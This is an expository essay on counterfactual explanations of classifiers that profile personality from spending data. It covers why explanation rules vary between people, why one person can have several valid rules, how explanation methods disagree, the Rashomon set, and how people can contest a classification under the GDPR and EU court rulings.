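Jaccard similarity can understate how alike two rules are. B and D score only 0.5, although B's rule contains every feature in D's, because B's extra features count as disagreement. Dividing the number of shared features by the length of the shorter rule would give 1. H scores 0 with B, C, D and F, although all five rules involve shops, because H's rule concerns the money spent there and the others concern the number of transactions. Jaccard similarity also treats pets and vets as no more alike than pets and insurance. An analyst who wants to know whether people were put in a class for similar reasons has to look at the features themselves.

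### How one formula produces many rules

For a model that adds up weights, the condition for a rule is simple to write down. Let s be a person's score, t the threshold, wᵢ the weight of feature i, xᵢ the person's value for it and rᵢ its reference value. Changing the features in a set E takes the person out of the class if

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) > s − t

where the sum runs over the features in E. The left side is how far the score falls, and the right side is how far the person is above the threshold. Ana is 2 above the threshold of 5, Ben is exactly on it and Cora is 8 above it. Pets, with a weight of 4, is enough for Ana but not for Cora, and Ben has no spending on pets to remove.

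The weights, reference values and threshold are the same for everyone. Only the person's own values, and the score computed from them, vary. Random forests don't add up weights, so this condition doesn't apply to them directly, but a trained forest is also fixed and applies the same trees to everyone.

How much the rules vary depends partly on how sparse the data are. The median user spent money in only 43 of the 285 categories. If the average is close to that, at most about 86 categories can have spending from half the users or more, so around 200 must have a median of zero. A rule can include one of those categories only for people who spent something there, since everyone else's value already equals the reference value. Two people with different spending habits therefore have different features available for their rules.

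On the poster, for example, tobacco ranks 73rd of the 578 features in overall importance for the neuroticism model, yet it appears twice in G's rule. A feature that matters a great deal for the few people who have it can still rank low in a list that covers everyone.

Rules also differ because features can be combined in so many ways. With 578 features, there are 166,753 possible pairs and about 32 million sets of three. Most of these combinations would not change a given person's class, but the forests had no small group of features that decided every case. In *Explainable AI for psychological profiling from behavioral data*, the slides for a seminar talk, Ramon, Matz and colleagues say such models are hard to understand because the data are wide and sparse, without redundant features. The same properties make the rules differ. By contrast, a lender that considered only income, and refused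 everyone earning below £20,000, would give every refused applicant the same rule.

With this many combinations, rules can be unique without being tailored to anyone. If 500 people each received a pair of features at random, about 99.7% would have a pair that nobody else had. The share would be about the same even if every rule consisted of "Shops" and two other features picked at random, because there are 166,176 such rules. The reported 91.1% is lower, as one would expect if some features appear in many rules and some rules are very short.

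### Rule length and confidence

The third cause of variation is distance from the threshold. Someone far above it needs a larger drop in score to change class, which usually requires changing more features. This is the most likely explanation for the correlation of 0.68 between rule length and score.

People with the same score can have rules of different lengths. In the toy model, someone who spends on subscriptions, taxis and fast food scores 8, as does someone who spends on pets, taxis and tobacco. The first person's largest weight is 3, and removing it leaves a score of 5, which is still in the class, so the rule needs two features. The second person can leave the class by removing pets alone. Rules are shorter when a score depends on one or two strong features than when it is the sum of many weak ones. The published rules vary in the same way. Person D, with a score of 0.65, has a rule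 with two features, while person H, with 0.64, has by far the longest rule (the paper gives its length as eight but lists nine changes).

A correlation of 0.68 means the score accounts for a little under half of the variation in rule length. For the trait with the lowest correlation, 0.44, it accounts for about a fifth.

A long rule is therefore a rough sign that the model is confident, in the sense that several of the person's habits would have to change before the label did. If a model has any predictive power, people who really have the trait get somewhat higher scores on average than those who don't, so true positives also have somewhat longer rules on average than false positives. In the study, the gap was 0.3 features. This is too small to help judge whether a particular person's label is correct, because rules contain whole numbers of features and those of the top eight alone range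 from two to at least eight.

The rules for false positives had an average of 1.79 features. Every rule has at least one feature, so at least 21% of the false positives must have had a rule with exactly one. These people would have been labeled differently if that one feature had been at its median value.

### Grouping the rules

If many people's rules have conditions in common, it may be more useful to explain their classifications together. Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, describe how this idea came up among dairy farmers testing a model that predicts which cows will get mastitis, an udder infection. The farmers often saw several similar cows with the same prediction. A separate explanation for each cow, with a different target for its white blood cell count, made the pattern harder to see.

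One method takes a person and four similar people in the same class. It first finds an individual counterfactual for each and notes which features change most often. It then takes values of those features from people in the other class, substitutes them into all five records and runs the model. The values that change the class of the most people become the group's explanation. In a simplified example based on a model of income, the individual explanations are that the model would have put Tom above $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week, Mary if she had worked 62 and Joe if he had worked 45. The group explanation is 50 hours for all three.

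Both sets of explanations are true of the same model. Tom, Mary and Joe got different explanations only because the software searched for each person's explanation separately. Some of the variation between people's rules may likewise come from the search rather than from the model or the people, since a program that looked for shared rules would have found more of them.

Warren and colleagues tested whether shared explanations help people predict a model's output. In their study, 207 people saw 40 income predictions with explanations, then guessed the model's predictions for 40 new cases. Participants got 81.6% right after seeing individual explanations and 83.9% after seeing group explanations, or 83.2% if the group explanations came with a hint that the person being classified belonged to a group of similar people. The differences between the three conditions were not significant. There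 was a significant upward trend across them, but it is weak evidence because the version with the hint scored slightly lower than the one without. Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room for improvement.

Other methods give a group a shared direction of change and let the size of the change vary. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, write this as

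x′ = x + k · d

where d is the direction that everyone in the group has in common and k is how far a particular person has to go. If everyone has the same d, the explanation is global. If everyone has their own, it is local. Their method can also settle on something in between, and it sorts people into groups and finds each group's direction at the same time. A penalty on the number of groups determines how many remain.

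Letting k vary makes a large difference. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 14 methods on 18 datasets. AReS, which looks for one fixed change for everybody, flipped the prediction for only 17% of people in a census dataset on income. Two methods that fix only the direction succeeded for nearly everyone on the datasets shown. But in the 2024 comparison, one of them worked for none of the images of handwritten digits, and the other for 30%.

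According to the benchmark, explanations for subgroups can be as reliable as individual ones, but they fit some members badly. People at the edge of a group have to move in a direction chosen for its centre, and may end up with a combination of values that hardly anyone has. Spending data may also be harder to group than any of the benchmark's 18 datasets, none of which has more than 64 features.

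One can explain a group by picking a few of its members' existing rules instead of computing new ones. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) does this for high-risk members of a network. It looks for the set of rules that covers the most members within a limit, such as a maximum total number of changes. A rule covers everyone whose own requirements it meets or exceeds. The method adds one rule at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most new members per change.

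Suppose the budget for Ana, Ben and Cora is three changes. {pets} covers Ana, {taxis} covers Ben, and Cora's rule, {pets, subscriptions, taxis}, covers all three people. Each rule covers one person per change, so the method may pick {pets} and then {taxis}. That leaves one change, too few for Cora's rule. The method therefore ends by checking whether any single rule within the full budget covers more people than the two it picked, and finds Cora's.

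Cora's rule is a poor explanation for Ana, who would have left the class without giving up her subscriptions. *GALACTIC* (2026), which extends shared counterfactuals to data that change over time, describes a general trade-off in which covering more cases usually requires either larger changes or more explanations. For example, combining the published neuroticism rules for B, C, D, E and G would produce a rule with nine features, although D needs only two of them. The combined rule might still fail for some of the five, because anyone below the median in a category would have to spend more there to reach it.

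### Does a unique rule mean an individual assessment?

Ramon and colleagues conclude on the poster that the model classifies people "for reasons that reflect their unique financial spending behavior". A reader could easily go one step further than the poster does, and infer that the model assessed each person as an individual. That inference needs three premises:

1. Nobody else received this person's rule.
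2. If nobody else received the rule, the model's reasons for the label apply only to this person.
3. If the reasons apply only to this person, the model assessed the person as an individual.

The first premise is true for most people in the study, but only relative to a particular sample, set of features and search method. That alone makes it a strange basis for the conclusion. If another user with the same rule joined the app, the first user's rule would no longer be unique, even though their assessment would be the same.

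The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing comparative from non-comparative complaints of unfairness. A comparative complaint concerns how one person fared relative to another. A non-comparative complaint is that a person received less than they were due, whatever happened to anyone else. Whether a person's rule is unique depends on a comparison with other people's rules, but being assessed as an individual sounds like something a person could be owed regardless of how many others get the same result. For example, a careful doctor who diagnoses two patients with the same fracture, for the same reason, has still examined each of them.

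The second premise is false. Ben's rule is {taxis} because taxis add 3 to his score and his score is exactly 5. Taxis add 3 to Cora's score too, and anyone with Ben's purchases would get the same score and rule. Income tax works similarly. The tax office applies one schedule to everyone, even though the set of entries that would have put someone in a lower band differs from person to person.

A unique rule doesn't mean that the person has a unique formula, or even a unique combination of features. D's rule consists of shops and subscriptions, which are also both in the rules of B, C, E and G. D differs from those four because changing these two features was enough to change D's classification. The combination may be very common among the app's users.

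The remaining premise, the third, depends on what an individual assessment is. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) sets a demanding standard for one. It argues that training methods and accuracy measures both rely on averages, so a model that works well overall may still be wrong for a particular person. Under this standard, anyone who uses a model to inflict harm on a person should first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care the greater the potential harm.

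In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), for example, the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences, ruling that whoever decides on a death sentence must first consider who the offender is and how the particular crime happened. Even a mandatory sentence based on a very detailed description of the crime can fail this test, because no one considers whether the rule suits the case.

Cen and Raghavan name three factors to consider: how much the model individualises its decisions, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. A unique rule is some evidence about the first, since it at least shows that the model used the person's own records, but it contains no information about the other two.

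They also list ways in which people become exceptions. One that is especially relevant to counterfactual rules is that a model may lack the information to tell two kinds of people apart. Perhaps Ben takes taxis because he broke his leg. The model has no feature for broken legs, so no rule can include one, and Ben's rule, {taxis}, looks the same as that of someone who takes taxis for another reason. A person assessing Ben individually could ask him why he takes taxis.

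Jorgensen defends a less demanding view of individual treatment in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. She considers the objection that the police violate a right to be "treated as an individual" when they use crime statistics to predict what a particular person will do. On her account, the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the rule of law. It allows statistical prediction, but it requires that people can anticipate and deliberately avoid the variables that will count against them, and it rules out relying on variables that reflect distributive injustice.

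Jorgensen's argument concerns criminal law, where the stakes and the state's duties are unusual. If one applied the same test to personality profiling, varied rules would make it harder to pass. A person receives a counterfactual rule only after being classified, too late to anticipate the classification, and when rules rarely overlap, they can't learn much from what happened to others. For example, someone who had never bought tobacco could hear that G's label depended on it and still not know which of their own purchases might count.

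So the inference fails under either account. A valid rule shows only how the label depended on this person's records, whether or not anyone else has the same rule.

### Explaining a classifier that barely works

An AUC of 62%, about the best the poster reports, is well above chance in a sample of thousands but is weak evidence about any one person. As a rough calculation, suppose that a third of users score high in neuroticism on the questionnaire, that the model puts a third of users in the class, and that the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. About 44 of every 100 people in the class would then belong there, compared with 33 if the class were picked at random. At an AUC of 53.4%, the low end of the range, about 36 would belong there.

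The other 56 people also have rules, which are just as valid and probably just as varied. A high share of unique rules is no evidence that a model has learned anything about personality. If researchers shuffled the questionnaire scores among the users and trained a forest on the result, the forest could learn only coincidences. It would still give everyone a score, and SEDC would still find sets of features that take people across the threshold. With 578 features to choose from, most of those rules would probably be unique.

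The variety of rules may partly reflect a weak model. A forest trained on data with little real signal will pick up many small accidental patterns, which give it more ways to put people in a class. A model that had found one strong cause of high questionnaire scores would give more people the same rule. But an accurate model of a trait with many different signs would also produce varied rules, so one can't tell from variety alone whether a model is weak.

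A specific explanation can make a weak label look better supported than it is. G's rule includes tobacco, and many readers will find it plausible that anxious people smoke. B's rule includes pets and vets, which people don't usually associate with neuroticism. Both rules came from the same forest, and the plausibility of G's rule is no reason to trust G's label more than B's.

Explanations of an inaccurate model are still useful, because its labels affect people if a lender or an employer acts on them. A low AUC shows that the model is often wrong, but a rule is needed to identify the records that led to a particular person's label. Someone like G needs to know both that the label would have been different with less spending on shops, tobacco and subscriptions, and that more than half the people who get this label probably don't score high on the questionnaire.

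## Why one person can receive several valid rules

Person G's rule is one set of changes that would have removed the label, but a different set might also have removed it. SEDC stopped at the first rule it found for each person, so the published table has one rule per person. The differences between its rows are between-person variation. Within-person multiplicity means that one person's classification has several valid rules. It is separate from between-person variation and would exist even if the model had classified nobody else.

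### Cora's four rules

Cora scores 13 in the toy model, so a rule for her has to remove at least 9 points to bring her below the threshold of 5. Exactly four irreducible rules do so (each feature's weight is in brackets):

| Rule | Points removed | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| pets (4), subscriptions (3), taxis (3) | 10 | 3 |
| pets (4), subscriptions (3), fast food (2) | 9 | 4 |
| pets (4), taxis (3), fast food (2) | 9 | 4 |
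| subscriptions (3), taxis (3), fast food (2), tobacco (1) | 9 | 4 |

Every feature is missing from at least one of these rules, even pets, which has the largest weight.

Cora has several rules because she has far more points than she needs to be in the class. Any one of seven pairs of her purchases, such as pets and tobacco or taxis and fast food, would be enough to put her in it. A rule has to remove at least one purchase from each pair, and there are four ways to do that without removing any purchase unnecessarily.

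A person doesn't need a high score to have several rules. Ana would leave the class if either pets or subscriptions were removed, so she has two rules, {pets} and {subscriptions}. Ben also has two, {taxis} and {fast food}.

Suppose a fourth person, Dan, spends on subscriptions and taxis and scores 6. Removing either is enough, and SEDC returns {subscriptions} because it comes first in the data. Ana's reported rule is {pets}, so she and Dan appear to have nothing in common, although {subscriptions} is a valid rule for both. The 91.1% figure for unique rules covers only the rules that SEDC returned, so some people with a "unique" rule may have had another valid rule in common with someone else.

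The number of rules can also grow quickly. If a person had 20 purchases of equal weight and had to remove any five to leave the class, they would have 15,504 rules.

### Several rules from one method

SEDC found two rules for Cora in the third round of its search and returned the one that left the lower score. Martens and Provost's original version would go on to list all four rules.

Other methods look for a varied set on purpose. The best known is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, review more than 30 such methods and explain that DiCE builds diversity into the quantity it optimises. In simplified form, it looks for k altered versions of a person's data, e₁ to eₖ, that all flip the class and that minimise

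Σ d(x, eᵢ) − λ · div(e₁, …, eₖ)

The sum is the total distance of the versions from the person's actual data x, div measures how much the versions differ from one another, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

Suppose Cora is to receive two of her four rules, and the pair is chosen to minimize distance minus λ times diversity. Distance is the total number of feature changes in the two rules, and diversity is the number of features that appear in only one of them. Any two of the three-feature rules have a distance of six and a diversity of two, so they score 6 − 2λ. A three-feature rule and the four-feature rule together score 7 − 3λ, so that pair is chosen only if λ is greater than 1. Only the four-feature rule includes tobacco, so whoever sets λ decides whether Cora learns that tobacco can matter.

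Some methods produce different rules by rerunning the search and excluding earlier results. Others use randomness and can return a different rule each time for the same person and model. Laugel and colleagues warn that randomness doesn't guarantee variety, since two runs may produce nearly the same rule.

Even a deterministic method can switch abruptly between a person's rules. If two features lower the score by almost the same amount, a tiny change in the person's records can reverse which one lowers it more, and the method then reports the other feature. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2024) argues that a method returning a single counterfactual cannot avoid such jumps in every case. Returning several makes some guarantees possible, but the number required can be too large to be practical.

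### Different standards for a good rule

Methods also differ in what they count as a good rule. Some minimise the size of the change, some minimise the number of features changed, and some try to make the altered data plausible, meaning similar to the data of real people. One rule usually cannot be the best on all of these criteria. Laugel and colleagues tested one case from an artificial dataset and one from the Boston housing data. They used only two criteria, closeness to the original case and closeness to typical members of the other class, and combined them in several ways found in the literature. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data.

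Stefanowski (2026) writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that even very similar methods can produce clearly different counterfactuals, and that no single method is best. He and his colleagues pool the results of several methods. They discard any counterfactual that another one beats on some criterion and at least matches on the rest, then choose the remaining one that is closest to an ideal score on every criterion.

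Which rules survive this procedure still depends on the criteria used. If the criteria for Cora were the number of features and the remaining score, only {pets, subscriptions, taxis} would survive, because no other rule is shorter or leaves a lower score. If keeping her pets were a third criterion, the four-feature rule would survive too.

### How much the methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how the choice of method affects the explanation. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, then used 12 methods to explain both models' predictions for 200 cases per dataset, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Ten methods produce counterfactuals, including SEDC, DiCE and four versions of NICE, which starts from the most similar real case in the other class. The other two are SHAP and Anchors,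 which looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same.

In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten counterfactual methods found changes that would reverse the prediction. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. DiCE changed her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC's counterfactual was a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married but whose family role was "wife".

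Brughmans and colleagues used two measures of disagreement:

- Relative feature exclusion is the share of all features that are missing from *at least one* of the explanations for a case.
- Relative feature span is the share of all features that are present in *at least one* of them.

Cora's four rules score 100% on both exclusion and span. In the experiment, the ten counterfactual methods averaged 99.6% on exclusion. They averaged 62.1% on span for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks, and adding SHAP and Anchors raised both span averages to about 73%. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that someone with all these methods could keep almost any feature out of an explanation and get most features into one.

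Short rules leave out most features anyway, which makes the 99.6% less striking. As Brughmans and colleagues note, a single method's exclusion is 100% minus the share of features it changes. The version of NICE that aims for the fewest changes altered about 14% to 16% of the features, so on its own it would score around 85%. In the spending study, the average rule used about 0.3% of the features, so one rule per person would score about 99.7%, slightly more than the ten methods together.

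If 99.6% of features are missing from at least one explanation, only 0.4% can be in all of them. The methods therefore disagree about nearly all of the 62% or 63% of features in the span, with one method including a feature that another omits.

However, the span probably overstates how many features could appear in an irreducible rule. For the 26-year-old woman, the basic version of NICE changed six features, including her race and her capital gains, which it set to $8,614. The shorter answers show that the change in capital gains was enough alone, so the other five were unnecessary. The four methods that aim only for small changes had a span of about 36%, against 58% for the six that also aim for plausibility. The averages are also hard to reconcile. GeCo alone changed about 74% of the features on average, yet the span of all ten methods together is lower. This is possible only if the two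 averages cover different cases, perhaps because GeCo's average excludes people for whom it found no counterfactual.

The span ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets and hardly depended on whether the model was a forest or a network. None of the datasets had more than 168 features, so these percentages don't apply to spending data with 578 features. Ten rules of two features each could cover at most 20 of the 578, or 3.5%.

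Jaccard similarity, which ignores features that neither rule contains, avoids part of this problem. The two NICE versions that aim for small changes had a similarity of 0.81 for the forests and 0.88 for the networks. DiCE also aims for small changes, but its similarity to the sparsest version of NICE was just over 0.2.

### Equally accurate models

The model itself can also vary, because training often involves chance. A random forest retrained on the same data with a different random seed will contain different trees. Researchers call the set of models that perform about equally well on a task the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Weak models such as those in the spending study probably have many alternatives that perform about as well, because there is little signal to favour one over another.

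Suppose two other models are as accurate as the original one, and both also give Ana a score of 7:

| Model | Weight of pets | Weight of subscriptions | Ana's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | {pets} and {subscriptions} |
| Second | 2 | 5 | {subscriptions} |
| Third | 5 | 2 | {pets} |

If Ana gave up her pets because of the original model's rule, the second model would still put her in the class. Removing both features is the only change that takes her out of the class under all three models, although one removal would be enough under each. Ana's safest change is therefore not an irreducible rule for any of the three models.

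In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) used two credit datasets to test how often this kind of failure happens. They computed counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others whose error rates were within five percentage points, a fairly loose standard for calling models equally accurate. In nearly every comparison, counterfactuals that stayed close to typical approved applicants carried over to other models more often than those that made the smallest possible change, but they also required larger changes from people.

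One rejected applicant had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. A small-change method recommended reducing the 30-to-59-day late payments to two but *adding* two payments that were 60 to 89 days late. The method based on typical applicants recommended no late payments. The first recommendation relies on a quirk of one model that another model might not share.

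Pawelczyk and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked how anyone can tell which of several equally good models gives the correct explanation. For a decision already made, the correct explanation comes from the model that made it. Ana's label came from the original model, so the other two don't explain why she got it. They matter if she wants to know what to change before she is classified again, possibly by a new model.

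Recent work therefore looks for changes that would reverse a decision under many models. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives the example of a loan application that three equally good models reject. Asking for less than £10,000 would reverse one model's decision, while a term of more than ten years would reverse all three. The paper defines a separate kind of counterfactual for each case.

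Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the whole set of near-equal models instead of listing them. For a linear model that approves scores of at least t, the altered data x′ must satisfy

θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the score that the original model, with weights θ̂, gives to the altered data. The second is the largest reduction in that score under any model in the approximated set. It grows with ε, the amount by which a model may fit the data worse than the original does, and it also depends on H, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. On a diabetes dataset, 98% of the resulting counterfactuals for neural networks held under every model retrained with a different seed, compared with 86% for an older method called ROAR. Their average distance from the original data was 2.15, compared with 1.86 for ROAR.

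For linear models, the method of Turbal and colleagues provably gives a unique answer, which is the nearest point that flips the prediction under every model, for a given distance measure and ε. They say that the method therefore also resolves the problem of one person having multiple explanations. It does so only by choosing one of them, since points farther away would also flip the prediction under every model.

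A change that satisfies every model may also be out of reach. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, used 24 linear models of similar accuracy and limited how far applicants in a German credit dataset could change their features. At a limit of 2, with each feature measured in standard deviations, 92.5% of applicants on average could satisfy a given model. If allowed a different change for each model, 64.4% could satisfy all 24, and 57.2% could do so with a single change. Most failures therefore occurred because the applicant could not satisfy the strictest models within the limit at all, and relatively few because the models required incompatible changes. With a limit of 5, Jabbari's method succeeded for 99.7% of applicants.

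A change that satisfies the known models may not satisfy others. At the limit of 2, the method found a change that satisfied all 24 known models for 57% of applicants, but only 35.5% of applicants received a change that also satisfied 50 models not used to find it. On another credit dataset, the rate fell from 100% with the known models to zero when the additional models were included.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to reduce disagreement between models. They correct training cases that no good model can predict, repair biases in the region around a case, and reconcile pairs of models that disagree there. They can then condense the result into one simple model. This would help people who face several models, but Cora has four rules under a single model and would still have them if that model agreed with all the others.

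### Who gets to choose

Researchers disagree about whether several rules are a problem. Those who welcome them point out that a provider rarely knows which changes a person could make. Pawelczyk and colleagues reproduce an example in which a rejected applicant has three options: going from five credit cards to three, reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Someone who can't pay down the debt might find it easy to cancel two cards. Laugel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw several explanations of a classification understood it better and were more satisfied.

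Having more rules does not always help. In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) warn that a long list can overwhelm people, and that starting on one option can close off another. For example, taking a full-time job may rule out going to university. They suggest favouring first steps that many options share. Pets, subscriptions, taxis and fast food each appear in three of Cora's four rules, but tobacco appears only in the longest, so giving up tobacco first would bring her closer to meeting just that one.

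The benefit depends on the person seeing the options. Brughmans and colleagues stress that the provider usually picks the explanation, and they distinguish settings where both sides want the same thing, such as most medical care, from those where their interests conflict, such as a refused loan. When interests conflict, a provider could choose the rule that suits it best. The choice can also be arbitrary without any bad intent. Brughmans and colleagues recount an interview study in which 84% of practitioners said they regularly encountered conflicting explanations, mostly from importance scores, and tended to use the method they knew best.

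They consider three remedies. Showing people every counterfactual would let them choose, but could overwhelm them and reveal too much of a company's model. Combining the counterfactuals into a summary would require another algorithm, and different algorithms might produce different summaries. They therefore favour making providers document how they arrived at an explanation and submit their reasoning to an outside auditor.

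Both sides can be right about the same rules. Four rules are useful to Cora if she can see them all and choose among them. If someone else chooses one and shows her only that, the other three don't help her, and she has no way of knowing they exist. An audit would make the choice easier to check but would not by itself tell her what the alternatives were.

### A reason and the reason

Brughmans and colleagues emphasise that counterfactuals can disagree without any of them being wrong, since each describes a change that would flip the class. The mistake is to present one as the complete explanation. A message to Cora could read: "The model put you in this class because of your spending on pets, subscriptions and taxis." She would probably conclude that fast food had nothing to do with it, although fast food is in each of her other three rules. A more accurate message would be: "Without your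 spending on pets, subscriptions and taxis, the model would not have put you in this class. Other changes would have had the same effect."

One rule is enough to show that a set of features mattered, but showing that a feature did *not* matter requires knowing that it appears in none of the person's rules. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' example with three features, the only rule is {A₁, A₂}, so A₃ did not matter. Each of Cora's five purchases, however, appears in at least one of her rules.

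Some people have only one rule, and calling it "the reason" fairly describes what their label depended on. Everyone refused by the lender that considers only income shares the same rule and has no other. In the spending study, a person can receive a rule that no one else in the sample received and still have many other valid rules.

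## What a person needs in order to contest a classification

What someone needs to dispute a model's label depends on what they think went wrong. A record may be false, which is the case where a counterfactual rule helps most. A record may be true but something the model should not use. The records may be true and fair to use, but the person may not have the trait. Or the person may have the trait but object to a decision someone made because of it.

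### When a record is wrong

People can have inaccurate data corrected under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. But as Wachter and colleagues read the law in 2017, companies did not have to tell people which data a decision had depended on, so someone might have to check tens of thousands of items. With a rule that uses two features, they would only have to check the records behind those features.

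Suppose a bank's software mistakenly files a supermarket under "pets", and neither Ana nor Cora has a pet. Correcting the error lowers Ana's score from 7 to 3, below the threshold of 5, so she leaves the class. Cora's score falls from 13 to 9, so she stays in it. Ana therefore has grounds to have her label withdrawn, while Cora can only ask for a record to be corrected.

Cora still gains something. Each of her rules used to require at least three changes, but without pets, two are enough, for example subscriptions and taxis, so she would now need to find two more errors of that kind to leave the class.

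A single reported rule can also lead people to check the wrong records. SEDC reports {pets} for Ana. If the error were in her subscriptions instead, correcting it would lower her score to 4 and also take her out of the class, but she would have no reason to check them. Missing records are even harder to spot. In the version of the model where clothing has a weight of −4, suppose Ana bought clothes with cash and the bank has no record of it. Adding the purchase would take her out of the class, but no rule that uses zero as the reference value can include it, so she needs a copy of her data as well as the rule.

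### When the records are right

Someone may accept that a record is accurate and still object to its use. A borrower might think that a lender should ignore spending on medicines. A valid, irreducible rule that includes medicines is evidence that this spending made a difference, so the lender can't reply that the model would have reached the same result whatever the borrower spent on medicines and the other features in the rule.

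The reason why the record should not count has to come from the law or from an argument about relevance, not from the rule itself. The GDPR, for instance, generally bars fully automated decisions from using special categories of data, such as health data or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A record may have affected the classification even if the rule the company discloses leaves it out.

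If Ana shows that pet spending should not count, her argument applies to everyone who spends money on pets. The company would therefore have to retrain the model without that feature instead of deleting her record. The new weights might put her back in the class. If the weight of subscriptions rose from 3 to 5, for example, her subscriptions alone would be enough.

A rule helps less when a person disputes having the trait itself. False positives have valid rules too, so Ana's rule cannot help her show that she is calm. She would need evidence about herself, such as her answers to a personality questionnaire, and evidence about the model, such as its error rate. The spending model's many false positives are a strong argument against relying on its label for anybody, but they do not show that Ana was misclassified.

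A rule can at least give a person something specific to explain. Once Ben knows that taking taxis affected his classification, he can explain that he took them because he had a broken leg. A reviewer who believed him would have a reason to doubt the label, but not proof that Ben is calm.

The last possibility is that the label is correct and the decision is wrong. Suppose an employer rejects everyone who is in the high-neuroticism class or who scores below 60 on a skills test. An applicant who has the label and scored 50 would be rejected even without the label. A true rule for losing the label is useless to this applicant, who needs a counterfactual for the whole hiring procedure. Another applicant with the label scored 70 and was rejected because of it. If the label is accurate, this person's best argument is probably that neuroticism has little to do with the job, and no rule about purchases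 can settle that.

### Understanding, contesting and changing the outcome

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result in future. In their example of contesting, a borrower learns that low income led to a refusal and replies that the lender's income data are wrong or incomplete. If the data are right, the borrower can use the explanation only as advice to earn more.

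Knowing how to obtain a different result does not show that the present result is unjustified. A refused loan applicant may learn what income the lender requires, and that requirement may be reasonable. Correct and fair classifications also have counterfactual rules, so the existence of such a rule is not evidence of a mistake.

Wachter and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish contesting a decision from changing the outcome, because a challenge to an accurate but unwelcome decision is likely to fail. They also argue that a borrower can contest a decision based on income without knowing why the system treats income as relevant. That is right if the income figure is false, but much less convincing if the borrower thinks income should count for less, because the dispute is then about the reason for its weight.

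Confusing the two aims is also risky. If pets should never have counted, advising Ana to give hers up puts the burden of the company's mistake on her.

How much a rule helps also depends on what happens after someone objects, which Wachter and colleagues found the GDPR leaves open. They describe four possibilities:

- A human decides afresh and ignores the model.
- A human decides, taking account of the model's output or the person's objections.
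- A human checks the data and the processing, and the model then decides again.
- The model decides again without any human involvement.

If the model decides again, the rule predicts the result, at least for corrections to the records the rule mentions. Ana leaves the classification once the bank corrects her pets record, but Cora does not. Cora has a better chance if a human makes the new decision, because she can argue that none of her purchases reveals much about her personality. But that decision would not be fully automated, so she would lose the GDPR's special safeguards against it.

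A rerun is informative only if it uses the model that made the original decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend that companies compute counterfactuals when they make a decision, or keep a copy of the model. They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, and suggest that a company could promise the desired result to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. Such a promise would help people who want to change the outcome, but not those who believe the original decision was wrong.

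### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions, including those that rely on profiling, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

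Trait classifications can be hard to contest because the company that computes a score is often not the one that acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. If so, the agency would owe people no explanation, and the bank might not know how the score was computed. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that computing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

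The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a firm that sells neuroticism scores to employers who reject applicants mainly because of them. It would be harder to apply if a recruiter glanced at the score and then relied on interviews.

The main judgment on what a company must explain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

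The court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. This contradicts Wachter and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such binding right. According to the court, the explanation is mainly meant to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

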